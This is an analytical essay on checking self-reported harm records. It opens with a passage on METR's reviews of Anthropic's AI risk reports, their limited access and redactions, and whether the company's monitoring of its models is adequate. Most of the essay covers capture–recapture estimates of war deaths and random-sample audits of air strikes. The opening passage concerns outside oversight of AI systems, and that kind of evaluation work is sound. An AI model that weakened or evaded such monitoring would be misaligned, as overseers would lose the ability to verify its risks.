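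#### How much could METR see?

Jurkovic and colleagues called their October review "relatively lightweight". They based it solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. The company could veto publication or redact any part but did neither, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. Examples in the internal version that were missing from the public one led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

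METR's access has since grown. On 15 October Anthropic announced that it was giving six METR staff nearly the same access to internal tools as its own risk team, along with company hardware and desks, according to Akinai Kanehiro (2026), an editor at a Japanese news site. In a follow-up, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI that automates research. METR's earlier review of the February report (2026) had found that the section on the same subject did not adequately support its conclusion.

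Readers can't fully check an outside assessor's work. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR could freely share its main conclusions and describe what was missing, which is much better than silence. But outsiders have to trust METR's reading of the evidence, and METR says much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

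### Why some figures held up

The pattern also appears outside war, but not everywhere. Waymo's crash rates and the ranking scores of Epic's second model have held up best. In both cases, outsiders could compare the company's figure with outcomes across a defined set of miles driven or hospital visits, without waiting for someone to complain. ShotSpotter had a full list of alerts, but nobody established what had made the noise for most of them.

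Whether two sets of errors are independent depends more on where the information comes from than on whether the checker is a separate organization. Edgeworth Analytics was a separate firm, but it audited only the errors that clients had reported and the company had accepted. The hospitals that tested Epic's second model were also separate from Epic, but they still could not see untreated sepsis.

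The strength of each claim also depends on how much its record would have to miss for the claim to fail. Waymo's record would have to omit more than four-fifths of its injury crashes to erase its advantage over human drivers. ShotSpotter's claim has a much smaller margin for error. If one alert in ten were false, clients would have to report only one in 20 of those false alerts to produce the recorded false-positive rate of 0.5%. That is easy to believe when officers can't confirm or rule out most alerts. Nobody can do this calculation for Anthropic, because nobody knows how often its tests would miss a dangerous model.

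A wide margin is reassuring only if there is reason to think the record includes most of the harm. The coalition's record in Iraq also seemed to have a wide margin before the ground survey. A driver injured by a robotaxi can call the police, a lawyer and an insurer the same day. Many members of the families sheltering under a roof in Mosul were killed, and the survivors had no comparable way to get the harm recorded.

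## Estimating uncounted deaths by comparing lists

Investigators who can't reach the sites of air strikes can still learn something about unrecorded deaths by comparing two lists of the dead and counting the names on both. Biologists use the same method, called capture–recapture, to estimate how many fish live in a lake. They mark the fish in one catch, put them back, and count the marked fish in the next catch. If half of the second catch is marked, the first catch probably contained about half of the fish in the lake.

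### The two-list estimate

Suppose N civilians died. A military list names A of them, an outside list names B, and some names are on both. If the two lists have independent errors, the military list should include the same share of the outsiders' names as of all the dead:

overlap / B = A / N

Rearranging gives the estimate:

N = (A × B) / overlap

Say the military list has 100 names and the outside list has 400 (all figures are invented). If 40 names are on both, the military has found 10% of the people on the outside list. If it has also found 10% of all the dead, its 100 names imply 1,000 deaths.

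| Names on both lists | Different names in total | Estimated deaths | Estimated deaths on neither list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 490 | 4,000 | 3,510 |
| 40 | 460 | 1,000 | 540 |
| 80 | 420 | 500 | 80 |
| 100 | 400 | 400 | 0 |

When few names appear on both lists, the estimate is high but imprecise. With ten shared names, finding one more would lower the estimate by about 360 deaths. If 80 people are on both lists but spelling differences cause analysts to miss 40 of them, the estimate doubles from 500 to 1,000.

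*Doubly Robust Machine Learning for Population Size Estimation with Missing Covariates* (Dulce Rubio, Kennedy and Jewell, 2026) gives four assumptions behind the formula. The population must stay the same while people compile the lists, everyone must have the same chance of being on a given list, the lists must be independent, and analysts must match the names correctly. For air strikes, the assumptions of equal chances and independent lists are the hardest to defend.

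### When lists overlap too much or too little

Suppose 1,000 civilians died, 500 in the open and 500 under roofs. The military lists 18% of the deaths in the open and 2% of those under roofs, or 100 names. Outsiders list 70% and 10%, or 400 names. Even if neither group sees the other's work, about 64 names will be on both lists, and the formula gives 625 deaths instead of 1,000. Both lists consist mostly of deaths in the open, which raises the overlap and makes the lists look more complete than they are.

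Lists that cover different places cause the opposite error. Suppose 500 people died in each of two cities. The military lists 18% of the deaths in the first city and 2% in the second, while outsiders list 10% and 70%. The lists are as long as before but share only 16 names, so the estimate rises to 2,500.

Analysts can correct both errors by estimating each group separately and adding the results, which gives 1,000 in both examples. But the estimate for deaths under roofs would depend on a single name that appears on both lists. If two names happened to match, that estimate would halve, and if none did, analysts could not calculate it.

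Copying is worse. If the military built its list by accepting 100 of the outsiders' names, all 100 would be on both lists. The estimate would be 400, the length of the longer list, however many people had died. Partial copying can also make the estimate far too low. If 1,000 people had died, and the military copied 60 names and found 40 independently, about 76 names would match and the estimate would be about 530.

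### Why military and outside lists are rarely independent

*Estimating Prevalence of Post-war Health Disorders Using Capture-recapture Data* (2022) calls it list dependence when being on one list directly affects whether someone is on another. This happens whenever a military starts a review because an outside group has reported a death. US Africa Command acted on six reports of civilian harm in 2025, according to the Department of War. Two came from civil society organisations, four from open sources and none from the command's own crews or analysts. Any deaths it confirmed from those reports would probably already be on someone else's list.

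Two lists can also depend on the same online posts, as may have happened with the US strike on the Yemeni port of Ras Isa in April 2025. The day after the strike, the Houthi-run health ministry reported 171 injured, according to Cyprus Mail's *Deadliest US strike in Yemen kills 74, Houthis say* (2025). By that evening the reported death toll had reached 80, according to the German broadcaster DW. The Department of War later recorded the same numbers, 80 killed and 171 injured. Airwars lists 84 to 90 killed and 150 to 171 injured, and its timeline of the strike starts with posts on X by a Houthi-affiliated television channel.

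The department also used intelligence and imagery, so the match doesn't prove that it took its figures from the ministry. Still, it would be surprising if analysts who never visited the port had independently counted exactly 171 injured people. If the American and Airwars records both came from the same announcements, their close agreement would be no evidence that hardly anyone was missing from them, though someone comparing the two might conclude that.

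### What a third list adds

The best-known recent use of the method is in Gaza. *Traumatic injury mortality in the Gaza Strip* (Jamaluddine, Abukmail and colleagues, 2025) compares three lists of people who died between 7 October 2023 and 30 June 2024. Gaza's health ministry compiled one from hospital records and another from an online form where people could report deaths. The researchers compiled the third from obituaries on social media, extending earlier work by Airwars, which had matched names found online with official lists.

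The researchers estimated 64,260 deaths from traumatic injury, with a 95% interval of 55,298 to 78,525. The ministry had reported 37,877, or 41% fewer. The London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine, where several of the researchers work, points out that the estimate leaves out deaths from disease, hunger and lack of medical care.

The three lists contained 29,271 different people, according to Dulce Rubio and colleagues, who reanalysed the data. Applying the two-list formula to each pair gives three very different totals:

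| Lists | Names on each | Names on both | Estimated deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital and online form | 22,347 and 7,581 | 2,126 | 79,700 |
| Hospital and obituaries | 22,347 and 3,190 | 1,370 | 52,000 |
| Online form and obituaries | 7,581 and 3,190 | 548 | 44,100 |

If the formula's assumptions held for every pair, the totals would roughly agree. With only two lists, nobody could have noticed the problem.

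The pro-Israel blog Elder of Ziyon (2025) argued that the highest total was too high because the ministry had created the form to find people missing from the hospital list, so the overlap was bound to be small. The lists weren't mutually exclusive, contrary to what the blog suggested, since 28% of the people on the form were also on the hospital list. But 43% of the people in the obituaries were on the hospital list, so the form does seem to have drawn more heavily on deaths that hospitals had missed.

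A third list lets analysts measure and correct for this effect. The table below splits the dead by whether they had an obituary.

| | On the online form | Not on the form |
|---|---|---|
| **Obituary:** on the hospital list | 197 | 1,173 |
| **Obituary:** not on the hospital list | 351 | 1,469 |
| **No obituary:** on the hospital list | 1,929 | 19,048 |
| **No obituary:** not on the hospital list | 5,104 | unknown |

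All four counts are known for people with obituaries. If the hospital list and the form were independent in this group, we would expect 1,173 × 351 / 197, or about 2,090, to be on neither. The actual number is 1,469, about 70% of that. For people without obituaries, the same calculation gives 19,048 × 5,104 / 1,929, or about 50,400, on neither list. Applying the same ratio gives about 35,400 people on none of the three lists. Adding the 29,271 known names gives about 64,700 deaths, close to the published estimate, which came from averaging several more detailed models.

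#### The assumption that remains

This calculation no longer requires any two lists to be independent, but it does require the 70% to be the same for people with and without obituaries. Statisticians call this the assumption of no highest-order interaction. Nobody can check it without knowing the number being estimated. The 29,271 known names are equally compatible with a figure of 50% for people without obituaries, which would make the total about 54,500, and a figure of 90%, which would make it about 74,600.

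More lists don't remove the difficulty. *The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation* (2021) explains that every such estimate needs an untestable assumption, and that models which fit the same lists equally well can give arbitrarily different totals. It advises against producing any estimate if analysts can't find a suitable assumption. An early study of the conflict in Peru between 1980 and 2000 had six lists but pooled four of them to keep the analysis manageable, according to *Estimating the Number of Fatal Victims of the Peruvian Internal Armed Conflict* (2019). *Population Size Estimation with Many Lists and Heterogeneity* (2024) estimates about 68,000 victims in that conflict, and shows how the range widens as analysts allow for more dependence among all the lists at once. Publishing that range is good practice, but analysts still have to decide how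 much dependence to allow.

Such dependence is most worrying when something keeps the same people off every list. In a New York Times article republished by the NZ Herald, Francesco Checchi, one of the Gaza researchers, said that deaths go uncounted when whole families die together and leave nobody to report them. People also increasingly buried the dead near their homes without taking them to a morgue. A family that died together and was buried by neighbours could easily be missing from the hospital list, the form and the obituaries. *Deaths, injuries and detentions during civil demonstrations in Sudan* acknowledges a similar gap, as its lists may all have missed smaller towns and outlying regions. Two of those lists had also used social media.

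#### Criticisms of the Gaza estimate

Several experts agreed that the official count was too low but thought the study's estimate was too precise. Patrick Ball, a statistician who has made similar estimates for other conflicts, told the Times that a range of 47,457 to 88,332 might have been more appropriate than a single figure. That range covers the results of all the models. Michael Spagat, an economist who studies war deaths, said the study had convinced him that the true number was higher than the official one, but he called the analysis "a lot more uncertain" than the paper suggested.

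Dulce Rubio and colleagues object to averaging the models. Each model assumes a different pattern of dependence among the lists, and at most one of those patterns can be right. They also handled missing data differently, which matters because two-thirds of the people known only from obituaries had no recorded age or month of death. Their estimate is 59,441, with a 95% interval of 50,708 to 68,173. The official count is 36% below that. (They give the gap as 26%, which doesn't follow from their central estimate.)

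The ministry's procedures may explain part of the shortfall. In 2024 Spagat concluded that the ministry seemed to treat every verified death from the form as one it had already counted but not identified, even if the victim had never reached a hospital. Such a death would add a name to the list without raising the total. *Accounting for uncertainty in conflict mortality estimation* reports that recent studies found no evidence of systematic over-reporting, though some people have suggested that the ministry inflates its figures for political reasons.

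### A household survey of the same war

Spagat, Pedersen and colleagues (2026) later estimated violent deaths in Gaza without using lists of names. For *Violent and non-violent death tolls for the Gaza conflict*, they surveyed 2,000 households between 30 December 2024 and 5 January 2025. Interviewers asked who had lived in each household on 6 October 2023 and what had happened to them. Of 9,729 people, 393 had died violently. After weighting the sample to match Gaza's population before the war, they estimated 75,200 violent deaths.

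The survey covers six more months of war, so its total should be higher. Comparing how far the official count fell short in each period is more useful than comparing the totals.

| Study | Period ends | Official count | Estimated deaths | Shortfall in official count (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jamaluddine and colleagues | 30 June 2024 | 37,877 | 64,260 | 41% (32–52%) |
| Dulce Rubio and colleagues | 30 June 2024 | 37,877 | 59,441 | 36% (25–44%) |
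| Spagat and colleagues | 5 January 2025 | 49,090 | 75,200 | 35% (23–43%) |

The first two rows use the same lists, so only the survey is a separate check. It is a fairly good one because, as Spagat and colleagues point out, two of the three lists in the earlier study came from the ministry, whereas a family can tell an interviewer about a death that no hospital or official recorded.

The survey also has gaps, which would mostly make its estimate too low. Its teams couldn't enter northern Gaza, Gaza City or Rafah, so they interviewed people who had fled those areas. They couldn't interview households with no survivors, so both the survey and the lists can miss families who died together. The main estimate also treats about 12,200 missing people as alive.

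#### The dispute over two interview teams

Critics argue that the survey's estimate is too high. The demographer Sergio DellaPergola and the data analyst Mark Zlochin questioned its sampling in a letter to The Lancet Global Health, as AlphaGalileo's *Study Challenges Reliability of Widely Cited Gaza Mortality Survey* reports. They also suspected that relatives living apart had reported some deaths twice. In The Jewish Chronicle, Zlochin wrote that one team had carried out about 8% of the interviews but recorded about a quarter of the violent deaths. In one place, that team found deaths in 10 of 20 households, while another team a few buildings away found none.

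Spagat and colleagues had noticed the team's results and explained that it had worked in heavily bombed areas and in shelters that gave priority to bereaved families. Without that team, their estimate falls to 64,100, but the whole interval, 54,100 to 74,100, is still above the official count. Zlochin would also drop a second team, which lowers the estimate by more than a fifth and brings the official count within the margin of error.

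Dropping teams because they found many deaths could bias the result, because bombing hits some places harder than others. Zlochin's better evidence is that both teams interviewed unusually small households with few children. The survey counted household members as of the day before the war, so later bombing can't have made those households smaller. His criticism gives good reason to doubt the 35%, but less reason to think the official count was complete, since the three-list estimate doesn't depend on these interviewers.

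### Who caused the deaths, and were the dead civilians?

Comparing lists can show that people are missing from them, but not who killed those people. The Gaza studies estimate deaths from traumatic injury or violence, regardless of who caused them. The household survey counted a death as violent if it happened in or because of the fighting, and interviewers didn't ask where the person had died. Responsibility also could not be determined in the study of protest deaths in Sudan.

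The lists also don't show who was a civilian. Women, children and older people made up 59% of the listed dead with known age and sex in the three-list study, and 56% of the estimated violent deaths in the survey. The remaining men of working age include both fighters and civilians, and neither study separates them. JNS's *‘Evidence of bias’ in journal piece on Gaza war deaths, scholars say* describes a critical letter to The Lancet, which argued that nobody can call killing indiscriminate without analysing each battle. This is a fair point about what a death rate can prove legally, but it doesn't affect the estimate of how many people died. The researchers also acknowledged that some of those presumed dead may be alive in Israeli prisons.

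Disagreement about who counts as a civilian can also change the estimate. In the first example, the military listed 100 civilians, outsiders listed 400, and 40 names matched. Suppose the military knows that 100 of the outsiders' 400 are dead but considers them fighters. Under the military's definition, the outside list has 300 names and the estimate is 750 deaths instead of 1,000. An analyst has to apply one definition to both lists before counting matches.

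### From a death toll to a score for each strike

An estimated total does not show which strikes killed the people missing from the lists. In the first example, 540 of the 1,000 dead are on neither list. They might have died in ten strikes or in several hundred, and the difference matters a great deal when scoring harm forecasts.

Analysts can get closer by matching strikes instead of names. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the military records 20 strikes as harmful, outsiders record 60, and 15 are on both lists. The formula gives an estimate of 80 harmful strikes. Forecasts that added up to 20 would be perfectly calibrated overall to the military record but would predict only a quarter of the estimated harmful strikes. Matching strikes also avoids a problem with names. People who die in the same building tend to be on a list together or missing from it together, so forty matching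 names could come from two or three strikes.

The lists contain 65 different harmful strikes, so 15 are on neither. Analysts don't know which 15, so they can't mark those forecasts as wrong or give developers the correct labels for retraining. But the Brier score for strikes with the same forecast depends only on how many of them were harmful, so analysts could still calculate an overall score by estimating that number for each group.

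This method works worst where the military's record is poorest. In the earlier invented example, 300 of 1,000 strikes on houses harmed civilians and the military recorded six. If outsiders independently found half of the 300, about three strikes would be on both lists. Three matches would give the correct estimate of 300, but two would give 450 and four would give 225.

The lists might not be independent either. If the military found its six cases because outsiders had reported them, all six would match and the estimate would be 150. A system that gave every house strike a 15% chance of harming civilians would then look perfectly calibrated, even though the true rate was 30%.

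## Investigating a random sample of strikes on the ground

Auditors who can pick strikes at random and send people to the sites don't need two overlapping lists. Khan and Gopal came close to this in Iraq by visiting every air strike site they could identify in three areas, but they chose the areas themselves and had no forecasts to grade. A fair test of a harm forecast must also keep the forecaster from influencing which strikes investigators visit or what they conclude.

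### The design

The audit has six steps:

1. Freeze the forecasts before the strikes.
2. Obtain a complete log of the strikes.
3. Draw sites at random from the whole log, including strikes with no forecast harm and no complaint.
4. Choose investigators who do not know the forecasts.
5. Before they leave, fix who counts as a civilian and how to score doubtful cases.
6. Publish the results for each level of forecast.

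A force can freeze its forecasts without revealing them by giving the auditors a digital fingerprint of the file, a short code calculated from its contents that changes if anyone edits them. When the force later hands over the forecasts, the auditors recalculate the code and check that it matches. The file should also contain some random digits, because outsiders could otherwise try likely forecasts until one produced the same code. The audit should include strikes that never had a forecast, like the 2017 strike on two snipers in Mosul, as a separate group.

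A random sample can't include a strike that is missing from the log. The coalition's log in Iraq lacked direct hits on Qaiyara's main bridge and water plant, so auditors would have to test a log before relying on it. They could compare the log with the number of bombs aircraft took off with and brought back. They could also pick a few small areas at random, look for all the bomb damage there, and check how much of it matches strikes in the log.

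The draw should depend on a number that neither side controls, such as the result of a public lottery held after the force hands over the log. Complaints are a poor guide to which strikes to investigate. After the United States attacked Venezuela in January 2026, Airwars tried to report civilian casualties and learned that Southern Command, the headquarters responsible, had no mechanism for receiving such reports, according to The Intercept's *Internal Pentagon Report Reveals Hegseth Is Willfully Putting Civilians in Danger* (2026). The lack of a complaint about a strike there would therefore have been very weak evidence that it harmed no civilians.

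Investigators who know that planners expected no harm may search for less time, or explain away what they find. The military reviewers of the Zerai strike did something similar when they cited the planners' finding that the building held no civilians. For the same reason, investigators shouldn't know which strikes the force has already recorded as harmful.

If the forecast and the audit define civilians differently, that difference will look like a forecasting error. Existing military rules would not fully settle the definitions. The Department of Defense Inspector General (2026) found that the Joint Staff's instruction on civilian harm lacks minimum standards for assessments, such as a standard list of questions to answer. Auditors could publish two totals, one that counts doubtful cases as harmful and one that doesn't. McNerney and colleagues likewise recommended that the Pentagon use a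 range of estimates for civilian casualties.

#### Results by level of forecast

In the opening section's invented example, the force's record of 1,250 strikes matched the forecasts at every level. Suppose auditors visit a tenth of the strikes forecast at 1%, a quarter of those at 10% and all of those at 40%. Their findings are also invented.

| Forecast | Strikes | Sites visited | Sites where civilians came to harm | Share (95% interval) | Estimated harmful strikes |
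|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,000 | 100 | 12 | 12% (7–20%) | 120 |
| 10% | 200 | 50 | 9 | 18% (10–31%) | 36 |
| 40% | 50 | 50 | 22 | 44% | 22 |

The forecasts add up to 50 harmful strikes, but the audit estimates 178. The 40% forecasts implied 20 harmful strikes, close to the 22 that investigators found. The 10% forecasts may be too low, although the sample is too small to be sure. The 1% forecasts are much too low, and about two-thirds of the harm is in that group. Auditors who visited only the strikes that the system had rated dangerous would have concluded that its forecasts were accurate.

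The auditors must weight the findings because each harmful site in the 1% group represents ten strikes and each one in the 10% group represents four. Without weights, they would estimate from the 43 harmful sites among 200 visits that 22% of all strikes harmed civilians, but the weighted estimate is 14%.

### How many sites?

Suppose a force's record shows harm in one strike in 157, as the coalition's did in Iraq, but the true rate is 20%. If investigators visit 20 sites at random, the probability that they find at least two harmful strikes is

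1 − 0.8²⁰ − 20 × 0.2 × 0.8¹⁹ = 93%

The formula subtracts the chances of finding none (1.2%) and exactly one (5.8%). If the force's official rate were right, investigators would have less than a 1% chance of finding two or more harmful strikes among 20, so finding two would be strong evidence against that rate.

Investigators need to visit more sites to detect a smaller error in the official rate. If the true rate were 4%, a sample of 20 strikes would include two or more harmful ones only 19% of the time. In a sample of 100, investigators would find at least three harmful strikes 77% of the time, compared with 3% of the time if the official rate were right.

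Confirming that a rate is low is much harder. If investigators visit n sites and find no harm at any of them, they can be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than q when

(1 − q)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

For q = 1/157, n is about 470. If investigators find harm at one site, they need about 740 sites in all to support the same conclusion. Khan and Gopal visited 103 sites. A random sample of that size would rule out a rate above 2.9% if it showed no harm.

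An honest force could easily fail this test. If its true rate were one in 157, a sample of 470 would contain three harmful strikes on average, and the chance of finding none would be only 5%. To have an 80% chance of finding none, the force would need a true rate of about one in 2,100. A few visits can expose a gross error, but proving that the risk is low takes hundreds of visits, and the force is likely to pass only if its true rate is well below the rate it claims.

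Auditors would have to repeat the calculation for each forecast level. To show that strikes with a 1% forecast harm civilians no more than 1% of the time, they would have to investigate about 300 sites and find no harm at any of them. For a 0.1% forecast, they would need about 3,000 such sites.

The required sample size depends little on the size of the campaign. A sample of 470 is about 3% of 14,000 strikes, and the same number would be enough for a campaign ten times as large.

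### Estimating the total in two stages

Auditors can save effort by accepting the harm that the force has already recorded and sampling only the other strikes. Suppose, with invented findings, that a force records 89 of its 14,000 strikes as harmful. Investigators visit 150 of the other 13,911, chosen at random, and find that 27 of them (18%) harmed civilians. The estimated total is

89 + (27 / 150) × 13,911 ≈ 2,600

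The 95% interval for the total runs from about 1,850 to 3,560 harmful strikes. This implies that between 13% and 25% of strikes caused harm, and that between 2.5% and 4.8% of those harmful strikes are on the record. These ranges are wide, but even the lowest total is 20 times the number on the record.

The interval assumes that the 150 strikes are independent. To reduce travel, auditors might choose 15 towns at random and visit ten strikes in each, but investigations of strikes on the same town tend to share informants and mistakes. The formula that converted nine AI judges into about two independent ones also applies here. With a correlation of 0.1 between strikes on the same town, ten strikes provide as much information as about five independent ones, and the interval widens to about 1,600–4,000.

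Investigators should also check some of the 89 recorded cases, since a record can include harm that never happened. But if a quarter of the 89 were false, the total would fall by only 22, so most visits should go to strikes with no recorded harm. Doubtful findings among those strikes affect the total much more. If investigators were unsure about ten of the 27, counting all ten as harmless would lower the estimate to about 1,670.

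Unlike a comparison of lists, this estimate doesn't require outsiders and the military to find deaths independently. It also provides an outcome for each of the 150 strikes, so auditors can grade each forecast. But it depends on investigators reaching the sites and correctly determining what happened.

### Obstacles and partial remedies

#### Access and lost evidence

The most common obstacle is that strike sites are too dangerous to visit, which is why the Department of War did not go to those in Yemen. Sites sometimes become safe later, as in Raqqa, where Amnesty's researchers could work once the battle was over. In the meantime, investigators can phone residents, interview people who have fled, and collect hospital and burial records.

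A site that investigators can't reach has to stay in the sample, because replacing it with one that is easier to reach would favour places where the fighting has moved on. Suppose they reach only 120 of the 150 sites and find harm at 22. The estimated total would range from about 2,130, if none of the 30 missing sites had harm, to about 4,910, if all of them did. Sampling error would widen that range further. The result would be too imprecise to grade a forecast closely, but good enough to reject a count of 89.

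Evidence also disappears over time. Residents clear rubble and bury the dead, and survivors move away. Early visits help where possible, and the force can keep all its video and messages from every strike, including those that seemed to go well. Investigators may still learn something from old cases. At a workshop in November 2024, US Africa Command described its work on procedures for investigating reports about events more than five years in the past, according to the Department of War.

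#### Witnesses and secrets

Witnesses may face punishment for talking to anyone connected with a foreign military, or pressure to blame it for deaths it didn't cause. Investigators from the area may find it easier to win people's trust, and they can store names separately from findings. Publishing only totals for each forecast level also helps protect witnesses, because readers can't tell who spoke about which house. But readers then can't check individual cases, so a second team should have access to the files.

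The force will have secrets to protect, so auditors with security clearances could read the log and the forecasts, while the investigators would need only dates and coordinates. The auditors could mix in sites that another air force had bombed, so that the investigators wouldn't know which strikes were the force's. This would also test whether investigators tend to blame the force for strikes it didn't carry out.

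Clearances don't guarantee cooperation, though. When the Department of Defense Inspector General evaluated the Pentagon's plan for reducing civilian harm, policy officials refused to let the evaluators observe a steering committee meeting or use the tool that tracked progress. The tool relied on what each part of the department reported about itself, and an official admitted that the data were incomplete and inaccurate. The Joint Staff replied that it had verified the commands' reports, but the evaluators couldn't confirm this.

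#### Investigators' own mistakes

Investigators can miss harm, especially when a whole family has died. If they recognised only half of the harmful sites they visited, they would need to find no harm at about 940 sites, instead of 470, to certify a rate of one in 157.

False alarms are an even bigger problem for a force that does little harm. If investigators wrongly reported harm at 1% of harmless sites, they would report about five harmful strikes in a sample of 470 even if the whole campaign had hurt nobody. Sending two teams separately to some of the sites would expose careless work and give a rough error rate, but not mistakes both teams tend to make, such as missing people who left no relatives or neighbours to report their deaths.

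#### Who appoints the auditors, and who pays?

A military that hires its own auditors can choose agreeable ones or cut their budget when the findings are bad. Congress required the assessment by McNerney and colleagues, but the Pentagon's policy office commissioned it, and the text went through a Pentagon security review before publication. The assessment was still quite critical, so this arrangement can work. It would be safer for a legislature to choose the auditors and set aside the money before anyone knows the results.

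The Netherlands set a partial precedent by investigating its air force's 2015 strike on the car-bomb factory in Hawija. *Civilian harm mitigation in large-scale combat operations* (Karlshoej-Pedersen, Lewis and Dorsey, 2025) reports that the Dutch government set up the inquiry, known as the Sorgdrager Commission, in 2020 at parliament's request. In January 2025 the commission reported that the military had misread the area around the target and that its intelligence and oversight had structural failings. The commission was an outside check, but it covered one notorious strike and finished more than nine years after the bombing. In Britain, a minister can reject an allegation of civilian harm before publication, according to Airwars' *New analysis reveals extent of US erosion of civilian protection commitments* (2026).

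Money is probably not the main difficulty. Suppose each visit cost $10,000, a made-up figure that could be much too low for a war zone. Visiting 20 sites would then cost $200,000, and visiting 470 would cost $4.7 million. The Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence had an annual budget of $7 million before the recent cuts, and all the military's work on civilian harm cost about $80 million, according to Defense One's *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (2026).

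### US capacity in 2026

In August 2022 the Pentagon adopted a plan with 11 objectives and 133 actions for preventing, recording and responding to civilian harm, due to be completed by the end of September 2025. The Department of Defense Inspector General reported in May 2026 that the department had not fully carried out any of the objectives, although it had mostly completed seven by February 2025 (six, according to the report's appendix). Hiring was slow and the steering committee gave poor guidance. In February 2025 the acting policy chief and the Secretary of the Army each proposed drastic cuts. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had not announced a decision by April 2026, but parts of the department had already stopped work on the plan.

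The Army withdrew funding for a data platform that would have stored reports of civilian harm in a standard form. It had finished three of five trial versions and had planned to put the platform into use on 1 October 2025. The platform might not have been ready by then anyway, because the people who tested it found it unusable. Without it, the Center of Excellence lacks the intended tool for three of its nine legal duties. The Department of War says the centre has since looked into using existing systems instead.

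The centre's staff fell from about 40 to nine, a cut of more than three-quarters, though the department describes it as about two-thirds. Defense One reports that the number of people working on civilian harm across the military fell from just under 200 to about two dozen, some of them part-time. Central Command had told Hegseth that it needed at least nine of its 16 specialists, but it had one when the war with Iran began.

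Wes Bryant, who led harm assessments at the centre until 2025, told The Intercept that the inspector general's report was a "whitewash" and that the centre no longer has any view of investigations or operations. He lost his job after speaking out against the cuts, so he isn't neutral, but the staff numbers support his general point.

#### Reports from Iran

In May 2026 Senator Kirsten Gillibrand asked Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, about reports that strikes had hit 22 schools and several hospitals in Iran. Cooper replied, "There's no way we can corroborate that." The Intercept reported that he said the school in Minab was the only case of civilian casualties he knew of, while Airwars had listed more than 300 incidents.

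If the command can neither corroborate these reports nor rule them out, its record shows almost nothing about the accuracy of any forecasts for those strikes. Investigating a random sample of 20 sites could at least show whether the record was wildly wrong. Iran's government would have to admit the investigators, and it has an interest in showing them the worst damage. Choosing the sample in advance would limit that, as long as the government couldn't refuse visits to undamaged sites or coach the witnesses.

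#### Large wars

A bigger war would make it even less practical to review every strike. The Pentagon commissioned a study of this problem from Larry Lewis's organisation, CNA. In the resulting report, *Preparing for Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response in Large-Scale Combat Operations*, Lewis, Verleysen and colleagues (2024) conclude that assessing every incident would be infeasible in intense fighting. They recommend using new methods and data to estimate harm across the whole campaign.

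Random sampling suits this recommendation well because it produces an overall estimate without a review of every strike. Auditors would still need a reliable log and trained people. *Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response in a Large-Scale Contingency Operation Wargame* (Lewis, Olson and colleagues, 2026) describes a February 2025 exercise in Honolulu for the US command that covers the Indo-Pacific. Players came to see a civilian harm assessment cell as valuable, but the command didn't have one.

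#### The Pentagon's position

The Pentagon rejects the suggestion that it may be breaking the law. Elbridge Colby, the under secretary for policy, told the Department of Defense Inspector General that the department had appointed the senior official Congress required and that the Center of Excellence still had full-time staff. He saw no need for a plan to ensure compliance, and said reviews of the centre and the wider policy were under way. The inspector general answered that the law also requires the official to oversee specific work, such as uniform standards for recording and investigating harm, and that Colby hadn't explained how the department would do that work.

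Airwars reports that Hegseth told Congress in May 2026 that no country does more than the United States to keep civilian harm low. Airwars's own analysis found that the United States had gone backwards on almost every indicator. His claim is about effort, and a country could take more precautions than any other and still have a poor record of the results. The department has also resisted measuring the results of its plan. In 2024 it disagreed with a recommendation for performance goals and measures from the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress.

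The figures for Yemen partly support the Pentagon. Its count of 153 civilian deaths in 2025 is about 68% of the 224 that Airwars found reports of. That is a much larger share than in earlier campaigns. The Center of Excellence helped by advising Central Command on how to judge the reliability of local groups. But the two counts may share sources, as they probably do for the strike on Ras Isa, so comparing them can't show how many deaths both missed. *2025 Civilian Casualties Report Reveals U.S. Civilian Protection Gaps* (Zahn, 2026) argues that the military has still not accounted for dozens of victims from that year.

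The department may reverse some of the cuts. Defense One reported that in April 2026 Colby proposed restoring 70 full-time posts, about 35% of the original number, and that the commanders who had opposed the cuts supported him. WNMU-FM's *Pentagon explores partially restoring civilian protection program* (2026) reported that the Pentagon was still considering a partial restoration at the end of August. Colby's memo said the posts would cover investigations of civilian harm, reports to Congress and payments to victims, all of which staff could do without visiting the site of any strike that nobody had complained about.
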